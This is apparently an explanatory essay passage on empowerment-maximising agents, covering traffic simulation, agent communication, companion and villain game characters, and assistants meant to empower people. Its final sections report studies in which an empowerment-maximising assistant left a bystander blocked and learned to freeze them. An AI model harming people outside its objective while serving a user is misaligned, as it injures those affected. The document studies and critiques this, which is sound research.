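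### Do selfish drivers improve traffic?

It is hard to say whether one flocking pattern is better than another, because the flocks have no task, whereas traffic has an obvious measure of success. In *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Papala, Polani and Tiomkin replaced some of the cars in a standard traffic model with cars that maximise their own empowerment.

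The physicists Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg published the model in 1992. The road is a loop of cells, each empty or holding one car, and a car's speed is a whole number of cells per step, here from 0 to 5. At every step, each car goes through four rules:

1. Speed up by 1, unless already at the maximum.
2. Slow down if necessary to avoid hitting the car in front.
3. Slow down by a further 1 with a fixed probability, which stands for human inconsistency, bad weather and so on.
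4. Move forward.

The flow is the number of cars that pass a point per step, which equals their density multiplied by their average speed. When few cars are on the road, adding more increases the flow. Above a critical density, random braking sets off jams that travel backwards, and the flow declines.

An empowered car sets its own speed, accelerating by at most 1 but braking by any amount. It senses the distance to the car in front and that car's speed, and the same two readings serve as the sensor state for calculating empowerment. The calculation treats the other cars as following the standard rules and uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the empowerment of each state the car could reach. The car then takes the speed with the highest expected empowerment. Empowerment is low when the car is stuck close behind a slow one, because almost any action ends in braking. A larger gap and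 a faster car in front both raise it.

Up to 70% of the cars on a road of 1,000 cells maximised their own empowerment. Above the critical density, flow improved by up to about 27% when ordinary cars braked at random a fifth of the time, and by up to about 58% when they did so half the time. The average time cars spent at a standstill fell by up to 85%. The remaining jams were shorter and more thinly spread, and they formed only at higher densities.

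The improvement occurred only at medium densities. On a nearly empty road, empowered cars slightly reduced the flow, because a driver who keeps options open doesn't drive at full speed. On a very crowded road, keeping options open no longer coincided with moving faster, and the benefit disappeared. A three-step horizon extended the range of densities where empowerment helped.

Papala and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the empowered cars brake. Ordinary cars brake at random even when they are slow or stationary, which delays the break-up of a jam, while empowered cars don't. They add that drivers who preserve their own freedom to act seem to absorb the fluctuations that random braking causes. But the difference in braking is at least partly built in. In the published algorithm, empowered cars skip the third rule, so they would never brake at random whatever they were maximising. This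 exemption would help to clear jams even if no driver maximised anything. If ordinary cars brake at random half the time, a car at the head of a queue takes two steps on average to get going, while a car without random braking takes one. With 70% of the cars exempt, the average would be 1.3 steps, and a queue of 20 would clear in about 26 steps instead of 40. The larger gain where random braking is more common could therefore come from the exemption, from the speeds that the empowered cars choose, or from both.

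Papala and colleagues show that a road on which most drivers selfishly maximise their empowerment can carry more traffic than it does in the standard model. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from empowerment, because they don't compare their cars with cars that follow the standard rules without random braking. They describe the work as a proof of concept. They also report the flow only for all traffic together, so it is unclear whether the selfish drivers travel faster than the ordinary ones or help the others while losing speed themselves.

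### Do other agents break useless habits?

A lone maximiser can get stuck on anything that is easy to control, such as the useless dial with 64 settings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that other agents could provide "a natural brake" on this, so a shared world might not need the energy limits it proposes for lone agents. Other agents disturb whatever the agent is controlling and compete for it. They also change their behaviour, so what worked yesterday may not work tomorrow.

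The argument from disturbance is sound, within limits. If a neighbour spins the dial to a random setting one time in ten before the agent can read it, the dial's capacity falls from 6 bits to 4.95. The best square in the maze described earlier offered 5.52 bits, so the agent would do better there. Disturbing the dial about one time in 25 would make the two roughly equal.

But only an unpredictable neighbour reduces the agent's empowerment. If the neighbour always advances the dial by one setting, the agent can allow for this and keeps all 6 bits. The agents also avoid the loss if there are two dials and they take one each. Each then has 6 bits as long as it is left alone, and neither has any reason to interfere with the other. Selfish agents might well arrive at this arrangement, since the disc on the open plane steered away from an unpredictable neighbour without any agreement.

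Competition for a single dial won't necessarily break the habit either. According to the agenda, an agent would have to find new places with high control or defend the old one. If it defends its dial, it stays there. If one agent is much stronger, as with the linked pendulums, it may keep the toy. Even when a disturbance drives an agent away, it goes to the highest-scoring place left, which could be another toy.

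The crowd simulations offer some indirect evidence on whether a changing society prevents agents from settling. In the swarm of 1,000 agents, no highly organised structure lasted, because the agents' behaviour kept changing the statistics they acted on. This fits the idea, although each pattern gave way only to another pattern of crowding. The flocks did settle. The 125 selfish agents ended in one band of opposing streams, and Turner found that headings in a flock of 250 could stay correlated for around 100,000 steps. In those simulations, the other agents made up the routine rather than disrupting it.

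## What changes when agents communicate or care about each other's empowerment?

Two selfish agents can both gain empowerment by exchanging meaningless messages. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes the simplest case. Agent A sends a letter chosen at random, and B answers by a fixed rule that gives a different reply to each letter. Then they swap roles. Each sender fully controls the reply it gets, so with a 26-letter alphabet it has log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits of empowerment over that reply, even if nothing else in the world changes.

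Measured by empowerment, an agent that repeats back every message is a better partner than one that has information to share. Suppose A asks whether it will rain, and B, who has seen the forecast, answers yes or no. If A can't predict the answer, then the answer varies independently of what A did, so it adds nothing to A's empowerment.

Information from a partner can still help indirectly. For example, if B warns A that it is about to flip its hall switch, A can correct for the flip. But B gains no empowerment by giving the warning, so a selfish B has no reason to warn A.

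How much the agents communicate depends on which kind of empowerment they maximise. Potential empowerment only requires that the partner would answer if sent a message, so both agents could stay silent. Agents rewarded for the bits they actually transmit have to keep sending random letters, like the robot that fills its notebook with gibberish.

The figure of 4.70 bits follows directly from the definition of empowerment. The agenda's other claims about communication are conjectures, and it reports no experiments on them. It suggests that agents whose messages collide might learn to take turns, and that agents that use energy for each reply might refuse to answer. It also suggests that broadcasting the average of all messages to the whole group might support more complex collective behaviour, much as hormones do in a body. It proposes an experiment comparing groups with no communication, local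 messages only, a broadcast only, or both.

A selfish agent would get very little influence from such a broadcast. If 125 agents send Gaussian messages of equal power and each treats the others' messages as noise, then even a broadcast that adds no noise of its own gives each agent only ½ log₂(1 + 1/124) ≈ 0.006 bits. The broadcast's value to the agent would have to come from what it reveals about the group, and that information raises the agent's empowerment only if it helps the agent control something else.

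### Helping a neighbour stand

An altruistic agent maximises the empowerment of a specific other agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* tests this on the two pendulums joined by a tendon. The left pendulum still maximises its own empowerment, while the right one chooses the torque that most increases the left one's empowerment.

With this help, the left pendulum stood at many more combinations of torque limits, including some where it was too weak to right itself when both agents were selfish. The stronger the helper, the weaker the left pendulum could be and still stand. Both sets of runs used the same bodies and tendon, so the change of objective accounts for the difference. However, this evidence comes from one map of outcomes for one simulated machine.

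The helper can pull its neighbour up through the tendon, but it can't raise the neighbour's score by deciding to hold still. The program still computes every agent's probing distribution as if that agent were selfish, so the neighbour's score includes noise from everything the helper could do. For example, with a rigid bar in place of the tendon, power budgets of 15 and sensor noise of 1, the left agent scores 0.48 bits. It would score 2 bits if the calculation accounted for the helper's decision to hold still.

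In another simulation of a flock of 100 agents, one selfish leader acted freely and the other 99 maximised the leader's empowerment. The followers lined up with each other, and the leader moved against them. Its empowerment rose, because the alignment rule favours an agent that opposes its neighbours.

In the process, the followers gave up their own freedom to turn. In the simplified version of the alignment rule from the last section, an agent that opposes its neighbours has 2.90 bits of empowerment and one that agrees with them has 0.013. One leader and 99 followers would then have about 4.2 bits in total. If the neighbours' pulls cancelled out for every agent, each would have 0.5 bits, for a total of 50. These figures are rough because they leave out interference, but they show how altruism towards one agent can leave a group with much less empowerment overall.

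The paper also proposes that a group in a high-empowerment state should be easier to steer towards an outside goal. It compares this with ants carrying a load, where one ant that knows the way can redirect the team. The researchers haven't tested the idea on their simulated groups.

### Transfer empowerment and coupled empowerment maximisation

The altruistic pendulum gives no weight to its own empowerment. A companion in a computer game that did the same might get itself killed, or drift to a place where it could no longer help. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed a rule in 2016 that deals with both problems. (NPCs are non-player characters, the ones that the computer controls.)

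The rule uses a quantity called transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor reading:

E(A→B) = max over p(a) of I(A; S'_B | s),

where S'_B is what B senses afterwards. If A and B each have a lamp that only they can see, A's transfer empowerment over B is zero. If A's switch controls B's lamp, it is 1 bit. A jailer with the key to B's cell has transfer empowerment over B whether she ever unlocks the door or not, since the quantity covers the power to harm as well as the power to help. (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term in a different sense.)

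Coupled empowerment maximisation picks the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum:

α_C × (the character's own empowerment) + α_T × (its transfer empowerment over the player) + α_P × (the player's empowerment).

Guckelsberger and his co-authors chose weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for their companion by trial and error. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, a 2018 study by Guckelsberger and colleagues, started its adversary with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5.

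Suppose a character can stand either in a doorway that the player wants to use or just beside it. In both places, the character's own empowerment is 2 bits and its transfer empowerment is 1 bit. The player's empowerment is 1 bit if the character blocks the doorway and 3 bits if it doesn't.

| Where the character stands | Player's empowerment | Companion's total | Adversary's total |
|---|---|---|---|
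| In the doorway | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Beside the doorway | 3 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The companion steps aside and the adversary blocks the doorway. Flipping only the sign of the companion's last weight would make it block the doorway too, with totals of 0.2 and −0.8.

### A companion and a villain

Both studies used versions of the dungeon game described earlier. In the 2016 version, the player moved first, then the companion, then any enemies. The companion looked two moves ahead and had no information about the player's goal.

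When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy, even if the companion itself was in no danger. It did so at any positive weight on the player's empowerment, because a dead player has no empowerment. When the player left through a narrow corridor, the companion followed, although its own empowerment was lower there than in the middle of the room. It would have stayed behind without the transfer term, which kept it within reach of the player.

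In another scenario, enemies threatened the companion and the player at once. The companion first saved itself and let the player take a wound, then killed the player's attacker, then dealt with its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

The rule needed two changes to work this well. In the game, a wounded character can do as much as a healthy one until it dies, so wounds didn't lower the player's empowerment, and the companion ignored them unless it foresaw death within its horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions more likely to fail as health declines. The companion also treated the player as a threat, because it assumed the player might do anything, including shoot it. They fixed this by having it disregard any move by the player that was likely to kill the companion. This builds in a little trust, and they regard some coordination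 of this kind as strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

The 2018 adversary adapted to its abilities and surroundings. Without weapons, it stood in the player's way. When it could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked every route back. When it could set off distant turrets, it chose the ones aimed at the player.

The researchers then gave the adversary the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just enough to prevent death, and never enough to allow escape. Keeping the player alive raised the adversary's own empowerment, because it could control a living player, and trapping the player in lava kept the player's empowerment very low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die. So the term for the adversary's own empowerment produced the cruelty, much as a two-step maximiser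 gains from leaving its neighbour in the well.

The studies describe behaviour in scenarios that the researchers designed. They didn't measure how often the behaviour occurred or test it with human players. The adversary also differed from the companion in its other weights and looked three moves ahead, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the sign. The studies do show that one formula can produce a wide range of recognisable helping and hindering without a programmer writing a rule for each situation.

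### Training agents to react to their partners

Agents that learn a task together can come to rely on each other's habits. Each learns what its partner usually does and stops paying attention, so the team fails when the partner changes. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, tried to prevent this by adding transfer empowerment to the task reward.

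They changed its definition so that the channel runs from one agent's action to the other agent's next action:

max over p(a_k) of I(A_k; A'_j | s),

where A_k is what agent k does and A'_j is what agent j does next. Agent j can only score well by noticing what k did and responding to it. Someone who walks straight ahead whatever a guide tells them gives the guide zero bits, even if straight ahead happens to be right.

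An earlier method by Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewards the influence that agents actually have on each other. That requires agents to keep varying their actions, which can disrupt a good routine. Transfer empowerment measures potential influence, so two agents can keep following the same routine and still score highly, as long as each would react if the other acted differently.

The 2020 paper reports that agents earned higher rewards sooner, and succeeded more often, in three tasks that required communication or coordination. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with tasks in which a speaker knows which landmark is the target and a listener has to walk there. The easiest task has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker can use one symbol for each colour. A harder task has six unmarked landmarks and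 only five symbols. A symbol then carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, while naming one of six landmarks takes 2.58 bits, so the speaker does better to watch the listener and give directions. A third version adds obstacles. The paper reports that transfer empowerment improved performance in these tasks too.

The task reward is essential here because transfer empowerment alone would reward the empty exchange of letters as much as useful directions. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that transfer empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward to select the good ones.

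### Could an AI simply empower people?

To help someone, an AI system usually has to be told what that person wants or infer it. Inferred goals are often wrong, and an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal effectively can do harm. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes how several research groups have instead had the assistant increase the person's empowerment and leave the choice of goals to them.

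Jacob Cannell went further in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that an AI might need to do little more than empower humanity, because having more options helps with nearly any long-term goal. If so, its designers wouldn't need a complete theory of human values.

The main objection is that people want more than options. Marrying, keeping a promise and giving away one's savings all close off possibilities, and people often do them for that reason. Suppose someone is walking from a hall with eight doors to a bedroom with one. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment over only the next few steps would carry them back to the hall if it could.

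Lengthening the assistant's horizon can account for the value of sleep, since a person who has slept can do more the next day, but not for someone's wish to give their money away permanently. Over a long enough horizon, every state can also end up with the same empowerment score. And the assistant may provide the wrong options, like the robot that gave a human seven useless toggles instead of the controls for their goals.

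### What happens to the person who isn't being helped

Earlier work on assistants of this kind mostly assumed a single human, but homes and hospitals contain more than one person. Yang and colleagues therefore built small grid worlds with three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, in some worlds after collecting a key. They aren't competing, since one person's reward doesn't affect the other's and both can stand on the goal square at once.

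The two simulated humans plan their routes by a fixed method, and the assistant learns by trial and error. The assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating the user moving at random and measuring how much the moves affect where the user ends up. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler measures of the user's options, such as the number of squares within reach.

They describe four example worlds in detail:

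| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | It freed the user, but left a box blocking the bystander's hallway |
| Walk around and push boxes only | It helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box from a distance | The bystander again lost empowerment |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more and more |

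The bystander was worse off in each of these worlds under all four measures. In the first world, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. But its objective didn't include the bystander, so it had no reason to prefer that option or to go back and clear the hallway afterwards.

Interference probably explains much of why the assistant freezes the bystander. The user and the bystander can't walk through each other, and the assistant estimates the user's empowerment as if everyone else moved at random. Freezing the bystander therefore removes noise from the user's channel. An assistant empowering agent A in the hall would have the same reason to lock B's switch.

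Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the first world by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box into place. But all 110 have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, with a narrow hallway and a user who starts trapped in a corner, so the result doesn't show how often this harm occurs in grid worlds in general. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it requires a bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout.

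The paper also includes a theorem about when such harm must occur. It compares the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Let η be how much more the assistant uses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, δ the least that each such action costs the bystander, and ε the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

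bystander's loss ≥ ηδ − ε.

With η = 10, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, for example, the bystander loses at least 1.5. This result assumes that the assistant chooses the harmful actions and does little more than add up the damage. Whether an assistant will choose them depends on the layout and on what it can do, so most of the evidence comes from the simulations.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to fall short. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward was significantly lower. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders,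 since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

A sum can also hide who has control. In the hall, if the assistant assumes that both people flip their switches at random, each has zero bits and the sum is zero. Locking either switch gives the other person 1 bit and raises the sum to 1. An assistant that maximised the sum would therefore lock one of the switches, with no preference between them. The person locked out had zero bits already, so the calculation doesn't count the lock as a harm to them.

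The "joint empowerment" that van der Heiden and colleagues defined in 2020 avoids this result. It treats everyone's actions together as the input to a single channel. In the hall, joint empowerment is 1 bit when both switches work, and locking one doesn't increase it. But it would still be 1 bit if one person's switch stopped working permanently, so this measure doesn't protect that person either.
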